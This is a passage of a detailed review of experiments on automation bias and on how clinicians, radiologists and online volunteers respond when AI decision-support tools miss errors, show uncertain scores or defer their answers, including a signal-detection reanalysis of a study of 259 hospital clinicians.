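Prescribing software checks orders for problems such as dangerous doses and drug combinations. Most orders trigger no warning, so an order with a missed danger looks like any other. Lyell and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had medical students prescribe in a simulated system with and without decision support. When the software failed to warn about an error, the students overlooked it more often than they did with no decision support. The effect therefore also occurs outside radiology, in a task where people can read all the relevant facts on the screen and don't have to find a faint shadow. But students have less experience than practicing doctors to rely on when no warning appears.

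### How radiologists combine an AI's evidence with their own

People in these studies seem to trust software too much, but a larger experiment found that radiologists, on average, trusted it too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays. For each reading, the radiologists received the AI's probability for each possible condition, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

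The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, but showing them its probabilities did not improve their average accuracy, even though their estimates moved toward the AI's. Seeing the probabilities improved accuracy when the AI's prediction was very confident and reduced it when the prediction was uncertain. It also improved accuracy for radiologists who were unsure of their own reading and reduced it for those who were confident.

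Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also double counted evidence by treating the AI's as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The researchers prove that automation neglect alone cannot make AI assistance harmful, because a person who gives good evidence too little weight still gains something from it. Double counting can cause harm.

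The two errors can partly cancel out when an AI gives no alert. In the earlier invented example, the patient's chance of pneumonia is really 15%, but the doctor double-counts the lack of an alert, lowers the estimate to 7% and wrongly gives no treatment. A doctor who gave the lack of an alert half that weight, on a logarithmic scale, would lower the estimate only to about 10.3%, just above the 10% needed to treat. But if the examination had suggested 12%, the same half weight would lower the estimate to about 8%, and this doctor wouldn't treat the patient either.

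Other experiments show much stronger deference. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. A supposed AI suggested a category for each one. It was right for the first 10 mammograms, which established its credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These figures count any wrong category as an error, so they do not show how many errors were misses.

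The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw a definite category from a system that had just been right ten times in a row, while those in Agarwal's saw a probability, which is easier to discount. But automation neglect is an average tendency, so even a radiologist who usually gives an AI too little weight will follow some of its errors.

Clinicians may also handle an AI's false alarms better than its misses. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. The AI had lower specificity than the human first readers, so many of its wrong opinions were presumably false alarms. Taib's readers were also good at dismissing false prompts but missed more of the cancers that had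 no prompt. A false prompt marks a specific place that the reader can check and reject, which a missing prompt does not.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence properly, most cases should go to the AI alone or a radiologist alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help. Their finding that uncertain predictions make radiologists less accurate is among the best evidence for withholding such predictions. But their estimate of how well radiologists work alone comes from readings in which the AI's predictions were never available. Like the simulations described earlier, their conclusion depends on the assumption that radiologists will read a case the same way when they know an AI has passed it to them.

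### From missed cases to withheld outputs

The studies differ in how strongly the software suggested that a sick patient was well. An explicit but false "normal" result suggests this more strongly than an unmarked image does. The last column of the table below again assumes that readers could tell sick patients from well ones as accurately as before, so any loss of that ability would appear as a larger change in the cutoff.

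| Study | What readers saw for the missed cancers | Miss rate without AI or CAD | Miss rate with it | Rise in cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues (results kept) | "Normal" | 3% | 33% | 1.5 |
| Taib and colleagues | No prompt on the cancer | 29% | 61% | 0.8 |
| Kunar and colleagues (one known cancer, rare) | No box | 10% | 26% | 0.6 |
| Alberdi and colleagues (visible cancers) | No marks | 46% | 67% | 0.5 |

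The largest shift occurred when the system explicitly labeled a case "normal", but the studies differ too much, and Bernstein's is too small, to prove that the wording caused it.

The three studies of missing marks are the better guide to silent suppression, because a suppressed alert also leaves the clinician with nothing to see. In the 1,000-patient hospital, ideal doctors would raise their cutoff by 0.58 when no alert appeared, and doctors who adjusted as little as the volunteers in the dot experiments would raise it by about 0.29. The three studies found shifts of 0.5 to 0.8, which are near the ideal figure or above it. If the hospital's doctors responded as strongly, they would miss 10 to 13 of the 25 sick patients whose alerts the software suppressed, compared with 6 without AI.

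That estimate leaves out the benefits of suppression, because the studies selected sick patients whom the software had failed to flag. Suppression should spare some well patients unnecessary treatment. The overall effect on misses depends on how many true cases end up without an alert. If an AI fails to flag 10 of every 100 cancers and readers become 32 percentage points more likely to miss those, as in Taib's study, they will miss 3.2 more cancers. The AI's prompts must then improve detection of the other 90 by 3.6 points to offset this. If the software also suppresses correct prompts for another 10 cancers, the extra misses rise to 6.4, and the prompts must improve detection of the remaining 80 by 8 points.

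An announced abstention does not imply that the patient is well. The clinician knows the AI has given no answer, so the miss rates in the table do not apply. If radiologists hesitate to contradict an AI on the record, as Bernstein and colleagues suspect, a notice of abstention should relieve some of that pressure, because the file contains no answer to contradict. Silent suppression could add to that pressure if the file shows only that no alert appeared.

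The wording of a notice may matter too. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, found that changing the wording of yes-or-no CAD recommendations changed how well people detected rare cancers. Unlike a notice of abstention, though, those messages still gave an answer.

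## Experiments outside medicine with AI that defers

Two research teams have tested people on cases that an AI had deferred. The tasks were spotting animals in wildlife photographs and sorting images of galaxies. Almost all the participants were paid volunteers recruited online.

### A deferral notice on wildlife photographs

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used pictures from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Wind and heat often set these cameras off, so about seven in ten pictures contain no animal. The study's AI sorted empty pictures from the rest and deferred to a person when its score fell within a middle range, which happened for about 1% of pictures. It was right on 97.8% of the pictures it classified itself but would have been right on only 57.7% of those it deferred.

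The 198 participants first practiced on 10 pictures with the AI's help. Each then judged 80 deferred pictures, half of which contained an animal. The AI's prediction was right for half of the pictures with animals and half of the empty ones. Participants saw 20 pictures under each of four conditions, with the prediction either shown or hidden and the notice "AI model deferred" either shown or hidden. The table gives their accuracy, with the approximate figures calculated from the averages in the paper.

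| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| **No deferral notice** | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| **Deferral notice** | 61.9% | about 59% |

The notice improved accuracy whether or not the prediction was visible, but showing the prediction reduced accuracy. The researchers assigned pictures to conditions at random, so the notice did not simply mark easier pictures.

Predictions did harm because wrong ones influenced people more than correct ones. On pictures the AI got wrong, accuracy fell to 41.9% when the prediction appeared without a notice, compared with an average of 50.6% in the other three conditions. Correct predictions raised accuracy by only 5.1 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues attribute this to the same pictures being hard for both people and the AI. Without any message, participants already agreed with the AI on about 70% of the pictures it got right but only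 45% of those it got wrong, so correct predictions could change fewer answers.

When the screen showed both the notice and a wrong prediction, participants returned to about 50%, apparently because the notice led them to discount the prediction. A hospital that wants to show clinicians an uncertain output could therefore reduce the risk by labelling it as uncertain, although the notice alone produced the best results here.

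Other experiments suggest that the best policy depends on the task. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied online fact-checking. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high and gave people the uncertain ones along with its prediction, but showing the prediction added almost no benefit beyond that of dividing the cases. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Noti and Chen in which people estimated risks for defendants awaiting trial. People did better when the system showed its risk score only if the score was predicted to be more accurate than their first estimate than when they always saw it.

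### What accuracy leaves out

Bondi and colleagues suggest that the notice worked because participants inferred that a picture was difficult and concentrated harder. They did not measure how long people looked, so this is a guess. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky provide some indirect support, since their participants put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction, and a notice of uncertainty might lead people to put in more.

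More effort should raise discriminability (d′), but the paper reports only accuracy by condition, not misses and false alarms. With equal numbers of animal and empty pictures, accuracy is 100% minus the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Many combinations fit the rise from 58.4% to 61.9%, including these three:

| Possible explanation | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
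| People concentrate harder | 42% → 38% | 42% → 38% | 0.42 → 0.61 | 0 → 0 |
| People only become readier to report an animal | 71% → 38% | 12% → 38% | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.85 → 0 |
| People concentrate harder but demand more evidence | 42% → 46% | 42% → 30% | 0.42 → 0.62 | 0 → 0.21 |

In the third row, accuracy improves even though people miss more animals. The second row requires people to start with a strong lean toward "no animal". There is some reason to suspect they leaned that way, because volunteers' mistakes in the original wildlife project were usually overlooked animals. A notice that made people suspect a hidden animal could then have improved accuracy without making them any better at telling pictures with animals from empty ones.

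The team has released aggregated data, which would help separate these explanations if they include the answers for each picture under each condition. Until someone does that analysis, the experiment is compatible with Jabbour and colleagues' finding that a notice made clinicians miss more diagnoses, because overall accuracy and misses can both rise.

The baseline also differs from having no AI, because everyone had heard about the AI and its deferrals and saw its messages on other pictures. A blank screen could therefore have affected their judgment too. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will hold for other data, other uses of AI or people with more expertise. They gave the survey to two experts who worked with the Serengeti pictures. The notice helped both, but the pattern across the four conditions differed between them.

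### Which cases the AI defers

In the wildlife experiment, the notice gave no clue to whether an animal was present, because the researchers had balanced the pictures. Real deferral rules usually do give some clue. Pesenti and colleagues tested three rules on chest X-rays checked for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The first deferred the cases in which the AI was least confident. The second compared the AI's confidence with a prediction of how well a human would do, and the third was trained together with the AI.

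Only 3.21% of the training images showed a pneumothorax. When the team set the rules to defer about 10% of all X-rays, the rules deferred 38% to 48% of those showing the condition. If the condition were equally common among the patients the AI is used on, 32 of every 1,000 X-rays would show it, and the 100 deferred X-rays would include 12 to 16 of those. The condition would be four or five times as common in the deferred group as overall, but at least 84% of the deferred patients would not have it.

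Deferred cases can also come mostly from a class that was rare in training. Pesenti and colleagues removed many examples of one type of galaxy from an AI's training data. That type then made up about 90% of the deferred images under two of the rules and 67% under the third, up from roughly half. Something similar might happen if a hospital trained a model on patients of whom few had a disease, then used it in a specialist clinic where many did.

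### Galaxies and the test-taker's effect

To see how people handle such lopsided groups, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 participants to classify 150 galaxies that an AI had deferred as smooth or non-smooth. Smooth galaxies fade evenly from the center, while non-smooth ones have visible structure, such as spiral arms. Participants read in the instructions that the AI had judged it safer or better to involve a human. They saw six examples of each type and did four practice trials, but nobody told them what share of the galaxies were smooth or whether their answers were right.

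Half of the galaxies were smooth in one group, 90% in another and 10% in the third. People's accuracy fell on the common type, whereas the prevalence effect would lead them to overlook the rare type. In the table, "non-smooth" counts as the "present" answer, and the approximate accuracies come from the overall averages.

| Share of galaxies that were smooth | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth | d′ | c |
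|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | about 78% | 1.4 | −0.10 |
| 90% | 62% | 86% | 1.4 | −0.39 |
| 10% | 79% | about 65% | 1.2 | 0.21 |

Most of the change was in the criterion, c. People became readier to report a non-smooth galaxy when such galaxies were rare, and demanded more evidence when they were common. In each case, c moved about 0.3 in the wrong direction. If both kinds of error were equally bad, an ideal observer would have moved it about 1.6 in the opposite direction. Overall accuracy fell from 75% to about 65% in both groups that saw an unequal mix, mainly because most of their images were of the type they now judged less accurately.

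Pesenti and colleagues think this may be an example of the test-taker's effect. Students who have answered "A" to several multiple-choice questions in a row may doubt themselves and choose "B", because they expect the correct answers to be mixed. The participants' answers were more evenly split between the two categories than the images were. In the group with 90% smooth galaxies, they answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time. They would have done so 67% of the time if they had kept the balanced group's cutoff.

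The researchers looked for more direct evidence in an exploratory analysis of the trials on which people switched answers. A switch was more likely to be wrong after a longer run of identical answers in the lopsided groups, but not in the balanced group.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same pattern can arise when people pay no attention to runs. When 90% of galaxies are smooth, a long run usually consists of "smooth" answers, so the next switch is to "non-smooth", which is usually wrong because few galaxies are non-smooth. If a person with the accuracies in the table judged every image independently, their switches would be right about 64% of the time after a single answer and 43% after five identical ones. The shift in the criterion is well supported, but the analysis of runs does little to show what caused it.

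Another possible cause is prevalence-induced concept change, a reversal of the prevalence effect that sometimes occurs when people classify items without feedback. Levari's team first demonstrated it by showing people fewer blue dots, after which they began to call more purple dots blue. Caruso and colleagues report a suggestion that people who keep answering "absent" start to doubt their idea of the target, which is similar to the test-taker's doubt about a run of identical answers. Both accounts predict the shift in the galaxy study.

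### Would clinicians do the same?

The participants were not experts, but expertise may not change the direction of these effects. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, had medical professionals and novices look for abnormal blood cells that can indicate leukemia. The share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20% during the task. With feedback after every trial, both groups became more reluctant to report abnormal cells as they became rarer, though the effect was somewhat weaker among professionals. Without feedback, neither group showed much of this effect.

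The lack of feedback is therefore a more serious limitation, because it probably helps explain why the galaxy result is the opposite of what most prevalence research has found. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, also found that people were more cautious about reporting a target when it was rare, but only if they received feedback. Without feedback, the effect reversed slightly, which could have been due to chance. The reversal in the galaxy experiment was much larger than in either medical task.

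Clinicians also know roughly how common diseases are, even if they don't know the mix of deferred cases. Lyu and colleagues point out that this knowledge can produce the usual prevalence effect without any feedback. Because all of Pesenti's participants knew that the AI had deferred the images, the study can't show that deferral itself mattered. People might have responded the same way to an unbalanced set of galaxy images with no AI involved.

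The possible consequences for patients depend on which cases the AI defers and what clinicians expect of them. The table below assumes a d′ of 1.5 and equally harmful errors. Clinicians start with a cutoff suited to an even mix of patients with and without disease, so they miss 23% of those with disease and wrongly flag 23% of those without it. They then either learn the true mix and move the cutoff halfway to the ideal, or move it 0.3 in the wrong direction, as the galaxy volunteers did.

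| Deferred patients | Clinicians' response | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sick | Learn the mix | 7% | 49% |
| 90% sick | Respond like the galaxy volunteers | 33% | 15% |
| 90% well | Learn the mix | 49% | 7% |
| 90% well | Respond like the galaxy volunteers | 15% | 33% |

If most deferred patients were sick, the galaxy pattern would be dangerous because clinicians would miss about 29 sick patients per 100 deferred instead of 20, and would overtreat only one fewer well patient. If most were well, the same pattern would mainly cause overtreatment, with about 29 false alarms per 100 instead of 20 and one fewer miss.

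Clinicians are unlikely to assume that half of their patients have a rare disease. A radiologist who usually finds a pneumothorax in 3% of X-rays should lower the cutoff by about 1 for a deferred group in which 12% to 16% have one. A radiologist who wrongly expects half of the deferred patients to have one would lower it even further. Either change would reduce misses compared with the radiologist's usual practice. So if clinicians miss more cases of a rare disease after a notice from a system like this, they may be taking the notice as reassurance, since wrongly expecting an even mix would lead them to miss fewer.

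Pesenti and colleagues propose telling users that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. Telling them the direction and size of any imbalance would probably help more.

### Learning what an AI's confidence means

People may also learn from experience what an AI's signals mean. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 online participants. On each of 50 trials, participants watched moving dots for one second and saw an AI's answer about which color had more dots, along with its stated confidence. They then judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. Both colors had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its correctness. The AI was right half the time.

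| How the AI stated its confidence | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Participants quickly learned to correct for an AI that was too confident or not confident enough, but they had much more trouble when its confidence was reversed. In the reversed-confidence group, 44% of participants were still right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

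Li and Steyvers model the learning with an equation in which r is the AI's stated confidence and v is the person's estimate of the chance that it is right:

ln[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × ln[r / (1 − r)]

Here b is baseline trust and w is how strongly the person responds to differences in the AI's confidence. On average, participants began with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they expected an AI that reported 80% confidence to be right 83% of the time. After each trial, the model adjusts both numbers in proportion to the gap between that expectation and the result. With the learning rates the researchers estimated for the overconfident AI, one wrong answer at 80% confidence would lower the expectation for the next such answer from 83% to 75%.

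To interpret a reversed signal correctly, a person has to make w negative. Participants who failed to learn ended with a w close to zero, which means they ignored the AI's confidence instead of reversing it. A clinician who is reassured when the model defers, even though deferred patients are more likely to be sick, would face a similar problem. Experience might teach that clinician to stop feeling reassured but not to become more suspicious.

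Unlike these participants, clinicians can examine the patient, but other conditions would slow their learning. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback comes late or not at all. If an AI deferred on one patient in ten, a clinician would have to see about 500 patients, and find out the correct diagnosis for each of the 50 deferred, to get as much practice as the participants had.

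## The experiment with 259 hospital clinicians

Jabbour and colleagues tested an AI that defers on 259 clinicians who treat seriously ill patients at hospitals in nine US states. The clinicians had a median of five years in practice. About a quarter were physician assistants or nurse practitioners, and nearly all the rest were physicians. In an online survey, they diagnosed and treated patients first without AI and then with it. For about half of the participants, the AI withheld its wrong answers and announced that it was doing so.

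### The patients, the tool and the notice

The team wrote 45 cases based on real patients admitted to one hospital with acute respiratory failure between August and November 2017. Each case included a medical history, a physical exam, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Participants considered three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none. At least four physicians reviewed each patient's full record and rated how likely each cause was, and the team averaged their ratings to establish the right answers.

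Participants rated the likelihood of each cause, and the researchers counted any rating of 50 or more out of 100 as a diagnosis. Participants also chose treatments, and the correct ones were antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

Everyone judged three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI scored each possible cause from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more counted as a prediction that the condition was present. For three of the six patients, at least one score was wrong. 125 participants saw every score. For the other 134, the researchers replaced each wrong score with "the model defers to you" and kept the correct ones. A participant in this second group might see a high score for heart failure, a low one for COPD and a notice where the pneumonia score should have been.

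Before seeing any notices, the group that would receive them had to answer a multiple-choice question about what a deferral meant. Two of the options were that the tool believed the patient had the condition and that it believed the patient did not. The correct option was that the tool "may or may not" believe the patient had the condition, and that participants should decide for themselves. Participants had to choose this option to continue, and they could return to the instructions at any time. The question did not cover how often patients had the condition when the tool deferred.

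The team had run a similar survey before, in which clinicians in 13 states viewed six AI predictions, either with or without explanations. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarizes that survey in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). The newer experiment handled the wrong predictions differently.

### Errors on the withheld items

The main results cover only the items that the AI got wrong. An item is one possible cause in one patient. The researchers compared how clinicians handled these items without AI, with the wrong score on the screen, and with the notice in its place. The figures below come from the revised paper, except those marked with an asterisk, which come from the first version, published in August 2025.

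| | No AI | Wrong score shown | Notice of abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment: misses | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatment: false alarms | 40% | 53%* | 41% |
| Diagnosis: misses | 39% | 44%* | 46% |
| Diagnosis: false alarms | 28% | 43%* | 21% |

The revision barely changed the results. In the August version, for example, treatment false alarms rose from 38% without AI to 40% after a notice, and diagnosis false alarms fell from 27% to 21%.

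Clinicians left significantly more sick patients untreated after a notice than they had without AI, an increase of 11 percentage points. They also missed more diagnoses, but that increase of 7 points could be due to chance. The August version's abstract gives only the relative increases, which sound larger: 35% for missed treatments and 18% for missed diagnoses. It does not mention that only the first was significant. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence estimates in medical AI, likewise cites the experiment as showing that clinicians miss more diagnoses and treatments after an abstention than with no model at all.

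Clinicians treated fewer sick patients when the AI wrongly scored them below 50, and overtreated well patients more often when it wrongly scored them at 50 or above. Replacing the wrong scores with a notice that the AI had no answer removed the additional overtreatment, but clinicians still left sick patients untreated about as often as when they had read that the patient did not have the disease.

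A hospital's overall miss rate also depends on the items for which the AI shows a score. On those items in the August version, clinicians missed 29% of treatments without AI and 22% with it, whether or not the tool withheld its other scores. This 7-point decrease was not statistically significant. If it is real, the 11-point increase in misses after a notice would outweigh it only if the AI withheld its score for more than about 39% of the true cases.

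### Stricter cutoffs or worse decisions?

The following values for discriminability (d′) and the criterion (c) were calculated from the paper's published average error rates. The paper does not report them.

| | d′, no AI | d′, notice | c, no AI | c, notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Treatment | 0.75 | 0.43 | −0.12 | 0.01 |

For diagnosis, the notice seems to have made clinicians require more evidence. They missed more disease but raised fewer false alarms, and they could tell sick patients from well ones about as accurately as before. If c had risen by the same amount and d′ had not changed, the miss rate would have been 47% and the false-alarm rate 22%, almost exactly what the researchers found.

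In the treatment decisions, by contrast, most of the change appears as a loss of discriminability. If clinicians had only become stricter about whom they treated, a miss rate of 42% would have come with a false-alarm rate of about 29%, but the actual false-alarm rate was 41%. Clinicians withheld treatment from more sick patients without treating fewer well ones.

That result is uncertain because the miss and false-alarm rates come from separate statistical models and the confidence intervals are wide. For treatment false alarms after a notice, the August version gives a 95% interval of 23% to 59%, which includes the 29% expected if clinicians had only adopted a stricter cutoff. For diagnosis false alarms without AI, the interval is 14% to 45%, and that range alone would allow a starting d′ anywhere between 0.4 and 1.4. Much of this uncertainty probably arises because all the withheld items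 came from just 23 patients. The changes between conditions may be more reliable than the rates themselves because the same patients appear in both, but the data cannot establish that clinicians became less discerning in their treatment decisions.

Averaging over clinicians who interpreted the notice in opposite ways could also have lowered the measured d′. But this would explain the whole drop from 0.75 to 0.43 only if half of the clinicians had a cutoff about 1.0 above the midpoint and the other half had one about 1.0 below it. The studies of missing marks on mammograms found smaller shifts, of 0.5 to 0.8, even though those readers were looking at an image that seemed to have passed a check.

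Oddly, treatment and diagnosis decisions also changed in different ways after a notice. Without AI, clinicians treated somewhat more patients than they diagnosed, which makes sense when leaving a disease untreated is dangerous. They treated 69% of the sick patients and diagnosed 61%, and they treated 40% of the well patients and diagnosed 28%. After a notice, the gap narrowed among the sick (58% treated, 54% diagnosed) but widened among the well (41% treated, 21% diagnosed). Clinicians who had become more cautious about leaving disease untreated would have widened both gaps.

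One possible cause is the way the researchers scored treatments. Doctors often give antibiotics for a severe flare-up of COPD, even without pneumonia. If the AI correctly showed COPD and deferred on pneumonia, a doctor might have prescribed antibiotics because of the COPD score. The researchers would have counted that as a false alarm for pneumonia. This could have kept treatment false alarms high while diagnosis false alarms fell, but it would not explain why more sick patients went untreated.

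### How common disease was among the withheld items

Conditions were present more often in the withheld items than in the items overall, so their prevalence would not justify a higher miss rate after a notice. According to the August version, always giving the more common answer would have been right on 53.5% of the withheld items and 68% of all items. The more common answer across all items was almost certainly "absent", because in the larger set of patients that the team used to set the AI's thresholds, only 31% had pneumonia, 22% had heart failure and 8% had COPD. The condition was therefore present in about 32% of all items, and in either 46.5% or 53.5% of the withheld ones, depending on which answer was more common among them.

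Even on the lower figure, an ideal clinician who knew this would have lowered the cutoff for a diagnosis by about 0.7 in response to a notice. The table compares what the clinicians did with that ideal shift and with the shift people typically make in laboratory experiments, which is half as large.

| Diagnosis of the withheld items | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (measured) | 39% | 28% |
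| Notice, ideal shift | 16% | 55% |
| Notice, half the ideal shift | 26% | 41% |
| Notice (measured) | 46% | 21% |

The clinicians moved in the opposite direction, so the additional misses were not a sensible response to how common disease was among the deferred items. They also could not have known how common it was, because nobody told them and they did not learn the correct diagnoses as they went along. A clinician who has to guess what a deferral implies about the patient can easily guess wrong, even after being told that it implies nothing.

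### Why a notice might lead to misses

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the notice to mean that the AI had found no sign of the condition. The diagnosis results fit this explanation well, but the treatment results fit only in part, since false alarms did not fall. The comprehension question makes a simple misunderstanding less likely but doesn't rule one out, because participants could retry until they chose the right answer. Someone who knows what a deferral means can also still be less worried by a withheld score than by a score of 80.

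The second explanation is availability bias. Clinicians saw scores for some diagnoses and not for others, and they may have overlooked the missing ones because the visible ones came to mind more easily. This could not have happened in the wildlife experiment, where a notice improved people's accuracy, because people answered only one question about each photograph.

Radiologists have long known of a similar effect, satisfaction of search, in which finding one abnormality makes a reader more likely to overlook another. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) had 20 radiologists read 64 chest X-rays twice, once with an artificial lung nodule added and once without it. Half of the X-rays showed some other abnormality. The nodule made the radiologists more reluctant to report the other abnormalities but did not affect how accurately they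 could detect them. They spent as long on the images with a nodule as on those without, so they had not simply stopped looking. The cutoff rose and discriminability stayed the same, as in the diagnosis results above.

An older experiment more closely resembles an AI that gives only some of its answers. Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007), in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, added simulated computer prompts that always marked the nodule and nothing else. The 16 readers still detected other abnormalities less well when a nodule was present, with the area under their ROC curve falling from 0.68 to 0.65. They also seemed to require more evidence before reporting those abnormalities than readers in earlier experiments without prompts, although that difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). A tool that reliably identifies one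 finding may therefore not keep readers from missing others, and may even make them require more evidence before reporting them.

Doctors who work from written cases also lean toward the diagnoses they are shown. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) asked 22 doctors to name up to three likely diagnoses for each of 16 cases, with two minutes per case. Half of the doctors also received an AI's list of ten possibilities. Of the diagnoses these doctors gave, 70% were on the list, compared with 55% among doctors who had not seen it. In the half of cases where the list did not include the correct diagnosis, 56% of the answers from doctors who had the list were still on it.

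The doctors in Harada's study could give only three diagnoses, so each one they took from the list left less room for others. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment rated all three causes separately and could choose as many treatments as they liked, so one diagnosis could have crowded out another only in their thinking. Harada's result is therefore weaker support than it first appears.

Some crowding out might be rational. If the AI correctly shows that a breathless patient has heart failure, that explains the breathlessness and gives the doctor less reason to suspect pneumonia as well. How much less depends on how often the two diseases occur together. They often do in older patients, and a doctor who stops looking after finding heart failure will miss the pneumonia in patients who have both.

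The third explanation, slower thinking, is the least convincing. Clinicians rated cases as harder when the AI deferred, with an average difficulty of 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.20 when all scores were shown and 1.17 without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that this may have prompted slower, more analytical thinking, which some research associates with more diagnostic errors. That association may exist only because hard cases take longer. In several experiments, telling doctors to be thorough or to go as fast as they could made no difference to their accuracy. The increase in perceived difficulty was also small, and the median time for the whole survey was 19 minutes in one group and 20 in the other.

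Data from the experiment could help separate these explanations. If clinicians read the notice as a "no", misses should rise by about the same amount regardless of the other scores on the screen. If visible diagnoses crowd out hidden ones, misses should rise mainly when the AI shows that another condition is present. If perceived difficulty is responsible, misses should rise mostly in cases that clinicians rated as hard.

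The explanations also call for different remedies. If clinicians are misreading the notice, a hospital could change it, for instance to state how often patients with a deferred condition turn out to have it. That would help less with crowding out, for which it might be better to withhold all of a patient's scores whenever one is unreliable, or to ask clinicians for their own assessment of each condition before showing any scores.

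### Differences between clinicians

After a notice, the miss rate rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had not used AI before but by only 2 points among those who had. Experience may teach people that a missing output is not a negative result, but the comparison is too small to show this. Only 78 of the 259 participants reported any earlier interaction with AI, and only about half of those saw notices. If each of them made two decisions about sick patients with a deferred condition, chance alone could easily move their miss rate by 10 points in either direction. People who have used AI at work may also differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as the kind of hospital they work in.

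The August version instead compared physicians with physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who have shorter training. Showing wrong scores harmed the second group much more. Their diagnostic accuracy on those items fell by 21 points, compared with 6 points among physicians. The notice affected the two groups more evenly:

| Diagnosis of the withheld items | Misses, no AI | Misses, notice | False alarms, no AI | False alarms, notice | Rise in c |
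|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 41% | 48% | 26% | 21% | 0.17 |
| Physician assistants and nurse practitioners | 32% | 42% | 20% | 16% | 0.21 |

Longer training seems to have protected clinicians from the effects of wrong advice but not of missing advice. The team did not test these differences for statistical significance because the groups were too small, with only 66 people in the second.

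Abstention could also change how people use the advice an AI still gives. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a series of personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice on every decision. The other used an AI that appeared to advise selectively, but the researchers chose at random when it would abstain. The advice was equally good in both groups, and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. When the AI sometimes abstained, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of its advice, while other participants tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly comparing an AI's advice with one's own opinion. Confident people seem to have welcomed a break from that effort.

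Jabbour's clinicians showed no clear sign of such a split. When the AI displayed a correct score, physicians made the right diagnosis 86% of the time if it never deferred and 87% if it sometimes did. For physician assistants and nurse practitioners, the figures were 82% and 84%. However, job titles are only a rough guide to how expert people feel, and six patients may be too few for anyone to tire of advice. If the finance result also applies in medicine, confident doctors might act on more of the remaining alerts, which would offset some of the diagnoses missed when alerts are withheld.

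### The missing comparison group

Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see either all the scores or the abstention notices, so the comparison between those two groups is the most reliable part of the experiment. Participants missed treatments at about the same rate with notices (42%) as with wrong scores (41%). A hospital that already uses such a tool and starts withholding its wrong outputs could expect less overtreatment and about the same number of missed treatments.

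The comparison with no AI is weaker because every participant judged the cases without AI first. Clinicians may have become less willing to treat as the survey went on, perhaps because they were tired or kept seeing similar cases. Misses would then have risen after the third patient even if the notice had no effect. Treatment misses on these items rose in both groups, by 10 and 11 points. Wrong scores are a good explanation for the increase in one group, and the notice is a plausible explanation for the other, but growing reluctance to treat could have contributed to both. Misses fell in both groups on the items with correct scores, so any such reluctance was too weak to cancel the benefit of good advice.

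A third group that judged all nine patients without AI would settle the question. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 31% and 42% would require about 300 decisions on sick patients in each group, and more after allowing for each clinician making several of them. The team planned its sample of 250 to detect a 10% drop in diagnostic accuracy and a recovery from it, which helps explain why the 7-point increase in missed diagnoses remains uncertain.

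Because of an error in the survey, some participants saw the same patient twice, first without AI and later with it. The team repeated its analysis without the second viewings and found no effect on the results.

### Withholding only the wrong answers

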